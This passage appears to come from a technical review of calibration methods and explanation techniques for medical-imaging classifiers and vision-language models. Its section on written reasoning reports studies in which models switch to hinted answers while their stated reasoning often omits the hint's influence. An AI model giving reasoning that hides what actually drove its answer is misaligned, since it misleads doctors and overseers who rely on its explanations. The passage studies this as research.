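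Suppose the X-ray classifier produces logits of 4, 2 and 1 for pneumonia, fluid and healthy. If the patient has pneumonia, the true class gets a probability of 0.84 and the log loss is 0.17. Doubling the logits to 8, 4 and 2 raises the probability to 0.98 and cuts the loss to 0.02. Larger weights in the last layer can do this without the network learning anything new about lungs. If the patient has fluid instead, the same doubling raises the loss from 2.17 to 4.02. Over many patients with these logits, all with either pneumonia or fluid, doubling lowers the average loss as long as fewer than about 7% of the predictions are wrong. Late in training, almost no predictions on the training examples are wrong, so confidence keeps rising, even if the network will be wrong about 20% of new patients.

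### From the 2017 findings to newer networks

Guo and colleagues observed this in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100. After 250 passes through the training data, they lowered the learning rate, and both the error rate and the log loss on test images immediately dropped. Over the rest of the training, the error rate improved from 29% to 27%, but the log loss rose again as the network's probabilities became less reliable.

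Guo and colleagues then varied networks' depth, width, batch normalization and weight decay. Making a network deeper or wider reduced its errors but raised its ECE substantially. Batch normalization, which keeps the values inside a network in a steady range during training, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, improved calibration well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. They did not claim that any of these four features causes miscalibration. Their 110-layer ResNet, a design whose layers add small changes to their input, had an ECE of 16.53% on CIFAR-100, compared with 4.85% for the five-layer LeNet.

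In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that some of the newest families were among both the most accurate and the best calibrated. Many readers had taken the earlier result to mean that calibration would keep getting worse as networks became more accurate. Two of these newer families, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, do not use convolutions, the small sliding filters on which ResNets rely. Their calibration advantage remained after temperature scaling, so lower average overconfidence did not fully explain it.

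In most model families, the larger models still had somewhat higher calibration error, though they made fewer mistakes. The amount of data used for pretraining (a first round of training on a large general collection) made little difference. For one ResNet, the ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185 with either 1.3 million or 300 million pretraining images. Minderer and colleagues suspect that the architecture itself matters, but they compared existing families and did not isolate the feature responsible.

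More recently, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, measured both calibration and the curvature of the loss (how sharply the loss bends as the weights change) throughout training. In a small network trained by ordinary gradient descent on CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, the two measures rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.83 on training images and 0.96 on test images.

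Their explanation is the margin m, which is the true class's logit minus the largest of the other logits. Let Q be the average of exp(−m) over the training examples and K the number of classes. Once every training example is classified correctly,

Q / K ≤ ECE ≤ (K − 1) · Q

and Q also limits the curvature, provided that small changes in the weights can move the logits only so far. Growing margins therefore shrink both quantities on the training data. A test image that the network gets wrong has a negative margin, and nothing in training pushes that margin up. With the training algorithm Muon, the margins became so large that the training ECE fell almost to zero while the network remained badly overconfident on test images. The correlation between curvature and test ECE was −0.10 for Muon and only 0.15 for AdamW, a standard choice for large models. Curvature is thus a clue to how miscalibration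 arises, but an engineer can't use it in place of a calibration test on new data.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction leaves the trained network alone and adjusts its output:

1. Set aside labelled cases that the network did not see in training.
2. Run the network on them and record the logits z and the true classes y.
3. Find the temperature T that gives the lowest average of −log softmax(z/T)ᵧ, the log loss on these cases.
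4. In use, divide every logit by T before applying softmax.

For the X-ray classifier, T = 2 lowers the probability of pneumonia from 0.84 to 0.63 and raises the probabilities of fluid and healthy to 0.23 and 0.14. Suppose the set-aside data contain 100 patients with the same logits of 4, 2 and 1, of whom 63 have pneumonia, 23 have fluid and 14 are healthy. The average log loss is 1.05 at T = 1 and 0.90 at T = 2, and T = 2 is very close to the best temperature for these data. Underconfident networks, which include some recent vision models, need a T below 1.

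T is easy to find. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the log loss is a convex function of 1/T, so a search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. Guo and colleagues found T in about ten steps and a fraction of a second. The method also works if a supplier reveals only the probabilities, because dividing their logarithms by T gives the same result.

Temperature scaling can go wrong when the network classifies every set-aside case correctly. The log loss then keeps falling as T approaches zero, so fitting T makes the network as confident as possible. A hospital that fits T on 50 easy scans, all classified correctly, could make an overconfident network more overconfident. Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring T to be at least 1, so that scaling can never raise confidence. Even a well-fitted T can fail when the inputs differ from the cases used to fit it.

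Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same positive number. This keeps their order, so the predicted class and the accuracy do not change. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other correction that is linear in the logits has this property.

With three or more classes, however, temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an example with two inputs. The logits of the first are −2, −3 and −3, and those of the second are 0, −0.1 and −3. At T = 1 the first input has the higher confidence, 0.576 against 0.512, but at T = 3 it has the lower, 0.411 against 0.428. Both of the first input's other classes have logits fairly close to the top one, so both gain a lot of probability as T rises. The second input has one class almost level with the top one and another far below it. With two classes, confidence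 depends only on the gap between the two logits, so the order is fixed. Such reversals affect few inputs in practice, so temperature scaling does little to make confidence better at separating correct answers from mistakes.

On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. Adjusting a single parameter, the temperature, was enough because the network was overconfident in much the same way across its predictions.

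### Other corrections and what they cost

Matrix scaling replaces each logit with a weighted sum of all the logits plus a constant. It is far more flexible, but it raised the ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.49%. With 100 classes it has 10,100 parameters, and Guo and colleagues had set aside only 5,000 images to fit them. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it has about a million parameters, and the fitting did not converge. Guo and colleagues concluded that any correction with tens of thousands of parameters would overfit a small data set.

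That conclusion no longer fully holds. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) adds penalties that constrain the extra parameters. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of corrections in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data. Structured matrix scaling ranked first on average on tasks with more than two classes, and on most of the image tasks in that group it beat rival methods in almost 95% of comparisons. Plain matrix scaling, which has the same number of parameters, was barely better than temperature scaling.

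For yes-or-no questions, Platt scaling turns the single logit z into the probability σ(az + b), where σ is the two-class form of softmax. The number a scales the logit as 1/T does, and b shifts all cases towards yes or no, which can change borderline answers. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher output should never mean a lower probability. If set-aside cases with an output of 0.7 were positive 80% of the time and an equal number with 0.8 were positive 70% of the time, it gives both groups a probability of 0.75. The resulting step function can follow any rising pattern but gives all cases on one step the same probability.

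In *CalArena*, smooth corrections such as Platt scaling on the logits outperformed step-function and binning methods. Binning methods did well on ECE computed with 15 bins, but they often made the Brier score worse than it was with no correction. A supplier who reports only the ECE could therefore choose a correction that discards useful information.

A deep ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. This usually improves accuracy but lowers confidence when the networks disagree, so the ensemble can be underconfident. If three networks put the probability of pneumonia at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the ensemble's confidence is 0.7. The third network is 0.7 confident that there is no pneumonia, so the networks' confidence in their own answers averages 0.83. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) found that well-calibrated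 networks formed an underconfident ensemble when forecasting El Niño, and corrected this with temperature scaling.

*Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) emphasises that the order of averaging and temperature scaling matters. Suppose three networks give pneumonia probabilities of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.25. Their average is 0.49, so the ensemble predicts no pneumonia. Scaling each network first with T = 2 gives 0.875, 0.366 and 0.366, which average 0.54, so the ensemble predicts pneumonia. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) notes that scaling after averaging always preserves the ensemble's prediction, while scaling before averaging lets engineers check each network separately.

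Training-time methods are designed to prevent miscalibration. Label smoothing, for instance, trains the network towards a probability slightly below 1 for the true class. Morosini and colleagues based their method, CalMO, on their analysis of margins. It penalises predictions that change under small, deliberately harmful changes to the image, and margins that vary steeply between nearby images. In a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, CalMO reduced the test ECE from 0.065 to 0.019 with the Muon optimiser, but only from 0.020 to 0.017 with an optimiser that already favours low curvature. Accuracy did not fall in any of the four comparisons. Each training step takes longer because the method searches for the harmful changes. Morosini and colleagues tested it only on small image models.

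| Method | What it needs | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Set-aside labelled cases | Under a second to fit | One number cannot correct errors that differ between classes |
| Platt scaling | Set-aside labelled cases, a yes-or-no question | Two numbers to fit | Assumes one particular shape of error |
| Isotonic regression | More set-aside cases | About ten times as long as temperature scaling | Merges cases and can overfit |
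| Deep ensemble | Several trained networks | Training and running costs grow with the number of networks | May be underconfident until scaled |
| Training-time methods | Control over training | Retraining, often with slower steps | Gains vary with the training algorithm |

A hospital that buys a finished network usually cannot retrain it, so it is limited to corrections that need only the network's outputs and labelled cases. A carmaker that trains its own networks can use any correction, but an ensemble of five networks needs roughly five times as much onboard computing for each camera frame.

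### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of a single answer with a confidence score. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik proposed an early version in 1998. The most practical form for DNNs needs a trained network, n held-out labelled cases and a tolerated error rate α.

For each set-aside case, the engineer computes a score that is higher when the network gave the true class a lower probability, such as 1 minus that probability. The engineer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold q to the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new patient, the set contains every class whose score would be at most q. With 99 cases and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. If that is 0.80, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.20. A patient with probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04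 gets the set {pneumonia}, and one with 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15 gets {pneumonia, fluid}.

The guarantee is

P(true class is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

and it holds however badly calibrated the network is. It assumes only that the new patient and the set-aside patients are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them was equally likely. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the scores, so it falls in the first 90 with a probability of at least 0.9. A poor network pays for this with larger sets. A set that lists every disease meets the guarantee but is of no use to a doctor.

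The guarantee holds on average across patients, so it can hide serious failures. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) gives the example of a skin clinic where 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. Sets that contain the right diagnosis for 92% of the white patients and 62% of the black patients still meet a 90% guarantee. In a real collection of skin images, the sets contained the right diagnosis more often than promised for harmless moles and less often for every other class, including melanoma, the most dangerous. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found the same pattern in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease, where extra coverage of easy patients offset a shortfall for high-risk ones.

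Engineers can compute a separate threshold for each class or known group if they have enough cases. A 90% guarantee needs at least 9 cases per group before it can exclude any possible answer, and a 99% guarantee needs at least 99. Engineers cannot extend these guarantees to every individual. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) explains that, for numerical predictions, a method that guaranteed coverage for each possible input without further assumptions would return intervals of infinite average length.

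*Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) adds that the guarantee may not hold when the data change, and that the coverage a particular hospital observes can fall below the guaranteed level even when the data do not change. The guarantee is also an average over random choices of the set-aside cases, and a hospital makes that choice only once.

### Confidence stated in words

Given an image and a question, a vision-language model generates an answer in text. Users often cannot see the logits, so they ask the model to state its confidence, for example as a number from 0 to 10. The model generates this number as text, and nothing in softmax makes it match the probability that the answer is correct.

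*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured how well such statements matched accuracy. On MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images from many academic subjects, the ECE was 0.047 for OpenAI's o3, 0.321 for its GPT-4.1 and 0.496 for the small open model Qwen2.5-VL 7B. The two models trained to use images within their reasoning, o3 and o4-mini, were generally the best calibrated, but even o3 had an ECE of 0.242 on MathVista, a test of mathematics with diagrams. Most models were worse calibrated when the same problem was presented as an image instead of text.

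Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested eight open models on questions about medical images. They first estimated confidence by asking each question 20 times and measuring how often the answers agreed. All eight models were overconfident, and larger models were no less so. Qwen3-VL's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.30 both with 2 billion parameters (0.86 against 0.56) and with 32 billion (0.95 against 0.65). Rewording the prompt did not consistently improve calibration, whether the confidence came from repeated answers or from the model's own statement.

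Platt scaling helped much more. For stated confidence on open-ended questions, it lowered the average ECE of the mid-sized models from 0.419 to 0.042. With equal-mass bins, the ECE after scaling was 0.100, so 0.042 probably understates the error. Scaling also leaves the ranking of answers by confidence unchanged. When InternVL3-8B answered closed questions, such as yes-or-no questions, a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one only 52% of the time, both before and after scaling. This counts ties as half, so chance would give 50%. Byun and colleagues improved the ranking by adding a separate signal of whether an answer depended on the image, which raised this percentage by an average of 5.3 points across all eight models and both kinds of confidence.

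Other groups retrain the model. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on medical questions and cut the calibration error by at least 60% without losing accuracy. In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. Their model gives separate confidences for its perception of the image and for its reasoning. The method combines them with a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower value, so 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.45. The reward is higher for correct answers and lower the further the combined confidence is from the outcome. There were no labels for whether the model's perception was correct, so the training estimates this partly by hiding 80% of the image and measuring how much the output changes. Across 13 tests, the average ECE of an 8-billion-parameter model fell from 0.401 to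 0.071, and its accuracy rose from 61% to 76%.

According to *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026), training a model for answers and confidence together can push its stated confidence towards either extreme. The paper instead proposes leaving the trained medical model unchanged and estimating reliability from the model's internal values before and after it answers.

A low ECE also doesn't show that a model's confidence depends on its reasoning. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested models trained with VL-Calibration. When they blocked the 8-billion-parameter model's access to its own reasoning, its confidence rose slightly on nine of ten tests. This isn't necessarily a fault, since working through a problem can reveal that it is hard. Stronger evidence came from a second experiment, in which they gave the model pairs of worked solutions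 that differed by one inserted error, in the description of the image, the reasoning or the final answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, confidence averaged only 0.065 higher for the correct version, compared with 0.084 before the calibration training. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" in the model's reasoning also did not consistently lower its confidence. A model can reach a low ECE by learning how often it is right on each kind of question, but its confidence then gives little warning that a particular answer is wrong.

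## How explanations are made and tested for faithfulness

Most explanation methods for images produce a saliency map, but they compute it in different ways and may mark different regions of the same image. Researchers test the maps indirectly, for example by hiding the marked regions and recording how the network's output changes.

### Gradients and Grad-CAM

An input gradient shows how much the score of a class would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network computes this number for every pixel. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) give the simple example of a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is its weights, (w₁, w₂).

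The gradient covers only tiny changes, so it can miss a region that matters. Suppose a score equals the brightness x of one region up to x = 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although darkening the region completely would bring the score down to 0. Integrated gradients solve this by following the image from a baseline x̄, often a black image, to the actual image x:

IG(x) = (x − x̄) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

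In the example, the slope is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. Multiplying the average slope of 0.5 by the change in brightness of 2 gives 1, the full change in the score. The result depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel always receives an attribution of 0, which is awkward on X-rays because a collapsed lung appears as an unusually dark area.

Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of coarse grids. Each grid Aᵏ records where in the image the network detected some pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight αₖ, and then computes

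map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

where ReLU is the rectified linear unit, which turns negative values into zero. If two patterns have weights of 0.5 and −0.2, a cell where they measure 4 and 1 gets 1.8, and a cell where they measure 0 and 5 gets 0. The software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image, so the map is blurry. A refinement, Grad-CAM++, weights each cell separately, which helps when a finding appears in several places.

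### Shapley values and LIME

Perturbation-based methods need only the network's outputs. Suppose a network predicts pneumonia with probability 0.1 when regions A and B are both hidden, 0.5 when only A is visible, 0.3 when only B is visible and 0.9 when both are visible. The simplest method, occlusion, hides one region at a time. Hiding A lowers the output by 0.6 and hiding B lowers it by 0.4. These effects add up to 1.0, yet revealing both regions raises the output by only 0.8. Occlusion counts part of the effect twice, because each region adds more when the other is visible.

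Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by revealing the regions in every possible order and averaging what each one adds.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 |

A receives 0.5 and B receives 0.3, which add up to the change of 0.8. As da Silva (2026) explains in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, this is the only division of the credit that satisfies a short list of rules, including that the credits add up to the total change. Because the values divide up the network's output, miscalibration affects them too.

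Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every combination of visible regions, which means more than a million outputs for 20 regions. SHAP is a family of methods that estimate these values without running every combination. One of them, DeepExplainer, passes contributions back through the network's layers and compares the image with a set of reference images.

LIME hides random subsets of an image's regions and fits a linear model to the network's outputs, giving more weight to altered images closer to the original. In the two-region example, with all four images weighted equally, the fitted model predicts 0.05, plus 0.5 if A is visible and 0.3 if B is visible. These credits match the Shapley values, but the model is wrong by 0.05 on every image because it adds separate effects and so leaves out how A and B strengthen each other. The error can be much larger with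 more regions. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns that such simplified models can look coherent but fail to capture how the network decides.

All these methods also need to replace a hidden region with something, such as a black, grey or blurred patch. The choice of patch can change the network's output, and therefore how much credit parts of the same image receive.

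### Attention, counterfactuals and written reasons

A transformer, the design behind most language models and many recent image models, divides an image into patches. In each layer, it updates every patch with a weighted average of information from all the patches. The model already computes these attention weights to make its prediction, so engineers often display them as a map. A large weight shows that information flowed from a patch, but later layers may ignore that information. The review *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* therefore cautions that attention weights do not reliably explain a decision.

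A counterfactual example is an altered input for which the network gives a different answer. For a chest X-ray, an image-editing model can repaint one area so that the disease no longer appears, and the engineer then runs the network again. If the answer changes, that is direct evidence that the area mattered, provided the editing model changed nothing else important. One image can have many counterfactuals, so a single example rarely gives the whole reason for the network's answer.

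Language models and vision-language models can also write out reasons for their answers. Many produce a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps written before the answer. These steps do not necessarily describe the computation that determines the answer.

### Tests that remove or restore pixels

A deletion test removes the pixels that a map ranks highest, a few at a time, and records how quickly the network's output falls. An insertion test starts from a blurred image, restores the same pixels in the same order and records how quickly the output rises. If f(x) is the original output and xₖ is the image after k of K deletion steps, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop:

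AOPC = (1/K) Σₖ [f(x) − f(xₖ)]

In the two-region example, deleting A first lowers the output by 0.6, and then deleting B brings the total drop to 0.8, so the average drop is 0.7. Deleting B first gives an average drop of 0.6. A map that ranks A above B therefore scores higher on the test, as it should.

However, the test checks only the order. A map that credits A with 0.79 and B with 0.01 scores the same as the correct one. Ozer, Guler and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging*, and add that deletion and insertion can create images unlike any in the training data. Greying out part of a lung may lower the predicted probability of pneumonia because it hides diseased tissue, or because the network was not trained on such images and responds unpredictably.

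Remove-and-retrain, which Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, avoids testing a network on images unlike those it was trained on. Researchers delete the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, train a new network on the altered images, and measure how much accuracy falls. Because the new network was trained on images with deleted pixels, a drop means that those pixels held information that the remaining ones do not. The test requires a new round of training for each explanation method and each share of pixels deleted. It also measures the accuracy of the new network, not the one being explained. For example, the classifier described earlier diagnosed pneumonia from a metal letter in the corner of the X-ray. If researchers delete the letter and retrain, the new network may learn to use the lungs and be just as accurate. The test would then count a map that faithfully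 highlighted the letter as a failure.

### Tests that randomize the network

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simpler check. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the maps before and after. A map that hardly changes cannot depend on what the network has learned. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

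Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, but guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero while computing the gradient, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same however many layers had random weights, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After the weights in several blocks of layers were randomized, the outline of a bird remained visible, although the pattern of positive and negative values had changed completely. The method multiplies the gradient by the input, so shapes in the photograph appear in the map whatever the network does. People who judge maps by eye could easily miss the failure.

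A method's test results can depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the weight test on images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed. Guided backpropagation marked the correct object, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. On medical images, Ozer and colleagues measured how often the brightest point of a map fell in or near the area that an expert had marked. For foreign objects on chest X-rays, guided backpropagation's score rose from 0.16 with random weights to 0.64 after training. For a small structure on heart scans, it rose only from 0.10 to 0.15.

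Failing a randomization test on the task at hand is a good reason to reject a method. But a method can pass and still mark the wrong region, because the test only checks whether the map depends on the weights.

### Overlap with experts, and a comparison on lymph nodes

Researchers also compare maps with regions experts have outlined. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the map and the outline share, divided by the total area they cover together. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the IoU is 50/150, or 0.33.

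A map's IoU with a human-drawn outline measures plausibility. For the classifier that used the metal letter, a faithful map would not overlap a radiologist's outline of the diseased lung, while a false map that marked the lung would score well. A low IoU can therefore mean that the map is unfaithful or that the network relied on the wrong evidence.

Da Silva's comparison used both overlap and faithfulness tests. It covered three convolutional networks that detect breast cancer in microscope images of lymph nodes. The data came from two Dutch hospitals and consisted of patches of 96 by 96 pixels, with pathologists' outlines for 2,847 patches that contained cancer. The comparison included two versions of LIME. One divides the image into square grids of seven sizes and adds up the maps, and the other averages the maps from three ways of dividing the image along visible boundaries.

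| Method | IoU | AOPC | Insertion | Deletion | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| LIME, square grids | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 8.3 |
| LIME, averaged | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 31.7 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 14.2 |

The IoU figures are for EfficientNetB3, the most accurate of the three networks, and the faithfulness figures are averages over all three. Lower is better for deletion and time, and higher is better for the rest. Grad-CAM++ agreed most closely with the pathologists, while SHAP did best on every faithfulness measure. A hospital choosing by overlap alone would pick a different method from one choosing by faithfulness.

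Speed may determine the choice between Grad-CAM++ and SHAP in practice. A whole slide yields 10,000 to 50,000 patches. Grad-CAM++ processes these in 10 to 50 minutes on one graphics processor, while SHAP takes roughly 40 to 200 hours. Da Silva suggests running Grad-CAM++ routinely and SHAP only on request for doubtful patches, but has not tested this in a clinic.

The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. Significance tests found no significant difference in overlap between Grad-CAM++ and averaged LIME or SHAP, even though the published confidence intervals do not touch. The overlap scores cover only cancers that the networks detected correctly, so they do not measure the quality of the maps when the networks were wrong. The deletion test replaced pixels with the image's average color, which creates the unfamiliar images that Ozer and colleagues warn about.

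Da Silva also reports a rank correlation of 0.81 between a network's accuracy and how much its maps overlap the outlines, and takes this as indirect evidence that the networks use real signs of cancer. The correlation calculated from the 15 published averages is only about 0.50, and those averages come from three networks.

### Checking maps against a verified cause

Overlap with the outlined region tests faithfulness if researchers first confirm that the network used that region. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*. They asked six vision-language models whether a chest X-ray showed a particular finding and kept the questions that a model answered correctly. They then used an image editor to remove the finding from the region that experts had marked. They kept a case only if this edit changed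 the model's answer and editing the rest of the image did not.

None of the 11 existing methods that Xiong and colleagues tested was reliable on these cases. On one of the three data sets, gradient-weighted attention covered 99.9% of the verified region, but only because it marked almost everything, and its IoU was 0.39. On the same data set, the IoU was 0.03 for attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, and 0.08 when the model itself was asked to point to its evidence. Grad-CAM reached 0.34 there but only 0.09 on another data set. Tuning the cut-off that turns a map into a box for three of the methods raised their average IoU across the data sets from 0.13–0.20 to about 0.26.

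Their own method, MedFocus, averaged 0.38. It locates 11 anatomical regions such as the heart and each lung, blacks out each region and some combinations, and selects the region or combination whose removal most lowers the probability of the model's original output. Because it considers only these regions, it could not single out a metal letter in the corner of an X-ray. If no region has a large enough effect, it returns the whole image, so a user can at least see that the anatomy does not explain the answer.

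The verified cases are also a small and favorable selection. For one general-purpose model, only 2.3% of the questions passed every filter. The test therefore measures how explanation methods perform only when a model is right for a reason that experts recognize. It leaves out wrong answers, which are the ones a hospital most needs explained.

### Whether written reasoning is faithful

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three conditions for faithful written reasoning. The text must be enough to determine the answer, it must include everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and the model must use the text to produce the answer.

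Researchers plant hints to check whether a model's stated reasoning omits something that influenced its answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favored that answer, and another that the model had chosen it before. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the suggested answer, and its reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and model size explained little of the variation. For hints about the model's supposed earlier answer, the rate was only 35.5%.

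These rates depend on how the responses are marked. A second automatic procedure put the overall figure at 82.6%. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found 74.8% where an earlier experiment had found 39%, and suggests that more explicit hints, a changed model and a looser definition of acknowledgment may explain the gap. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time but in the final answer only 28.6%, so a doctor who reads only the final answer would usually not learn that the hint had influenced it.

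Researchers can test whether a model uses its written reasoning by editing that reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) changed one clinical detail, such as the side of the body or the presence of a mass, in the reasoning of two medical vision-language models. They then had each model continue from the edited text as if it had written it. LLaVA-Med gave the answer that the edit implied in 73.5% of cases and MedGemma in 61.6%. When the same text was presented as outside evidence, the rates were 33.3% and 55.9%, so this version of the test alone would have suggested that LLaVA-Med's reasoning had little effect on its answers. In both models, answers were least likely to follow a change between left and right, which is worrying in medicine.

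Even at the higher figures, a quarter to more than a third of answers did not follow the text. An answer that follows edited reasoning also does not prove that the original reasoning produced the original answer. The model may have reached the original answer from the image alone and would have given it with any reasoning that agreed.

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step of a model's solution mattered without editing any steps. After each step, they let the model finish 50 times and counted how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model checked its own work in two steps that read almost alike. The first made no difference, while the second raised the probability of the final answer from 52% to 94%. Other language models that read the solutions were poor at picking out the steps that mattered.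 Training them for the task helped with wrong solutions, but on correct ones they reached only 10 to 20% of the best achievable score.

The researchers also gave a small model 100 moral dilemmas. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one step that clearly shifted the answer. With a hint, only 15% did, so the reasoning usually no longer affected the answer. However, a logically necessary step can show no measured effect if the model would have produced it in nearly every attempt.

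The faithfulness of written reasoning also depends on how hard the question is. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small programs to predict the final answer from two large models' internal values. On easy factual questions, these programs could identify the answer long before the written reasoning revealed it. Stopping the reasoning at that point shortened the text by up to 80% with similar accuracy. On hard science questions it shortened the text by at most 30%, which suggests that the models needed more of that reasoning to reach an answer. A written rationale is therefore least trustworthy as an explanation when the model finds the question easy or the prompt suggests an answer. Both are common in a clinic, where many cases are routine and a referral note often names the suspected disease.

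### Models that are interpretable by design

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should not rest on explanations added to a model afterwards. She reasoned that a simple explanation that always matched the network could replace it, while any other explanation must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation matches the network 90% of the time, it misleads users in one case in ten, and they do not know which. She also argued that saliency maps show which parts of an input a network uses but not how it uses them.

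Rudin also disputed that interpretable models must be less accurate. She found that short lists of rules often do as well as complex models when the data are tables of meaningful facts, such as a defendant's age and number of past offences. She proposed that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs equally well.

Images are harder to explain, because a single pixel means nothing by itself and no short rule about pixels identifies a tumour. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* (Fayaz, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a review of medical imaging, mentions two designs that address this. A concept bottleneck model first predicts findings that doctors have names for, such as an enlarged heart, and computes the diagnosis from those findings alone. A prototype network compares parts of a new image with stored parts of training images and adds up the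 similarities. In both designs, the explanation is a step in the calculation, so it cannot differ from what the model does.

The main objection to such models is that they can lose accuracy on images. A concept bottleneck discards any useful pattern that is missing from its list of findings. ProtoPNet, a prototype network introduced by Chen, Rudin and colleagues in 2019, was up to 3.5 percentage points less accurate at identifying bird species than the ordinary networks it was built on, although combining several prototype networks recovered much of the loss. Da Silva calls ProtoPNet's accuracy competitive but points out that it requires a new architecture and retraining, which is a practical obstacle for hospitals that already use a certified network.

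Built-in explanations can also be hard to understand. A prototype network measures similarity on internal values, so a pathologist can inspect the calculation and still not know what two matched patches of tissue have in common.

The dispute over Rudin's rule is about what to do when the interpretable model is less accurate. If a hospital switched to an interpretable model that was 3.5 points less accurate, it would get 35 more wrong answers per 1,000 scans. Fewer mistakes would reach patients only if seeing the model's reasoning helped doctors catch more than 35 additional errors in those scans.

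## How calibration and explanations affect each other

Occlusion, LIME, Shapley values and other perturbation-based methods calculate a region's importance from the probabilities a network gives for altered images. If those probabilities are wrong, the importances are wrong too. In the earlier two-region example, the network gave a probability of pneumonia of 0.1 with both regions hidden, 0.5 with only A visible, 0.3 with only B visible and 0.9 with both visible. Suppose all four probabilities are calibrated, and a second network gives the same ones except for 0.7 when only A is visible. Only half of the X-rays that get this 0.7 show pneumonia, so the second network is overconfident when only A is visible.

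| | Calibrated network | Overconfident with only A visible |
|---|---|---|
| A adds, if revealed first | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| A adds, if revealed second | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **A's Shapley value** | **0.5** | **0.6** |
| B adds, if revealed first | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B adds, if revealed second | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **B's Shapley value** | **0.3** | **0.2** |

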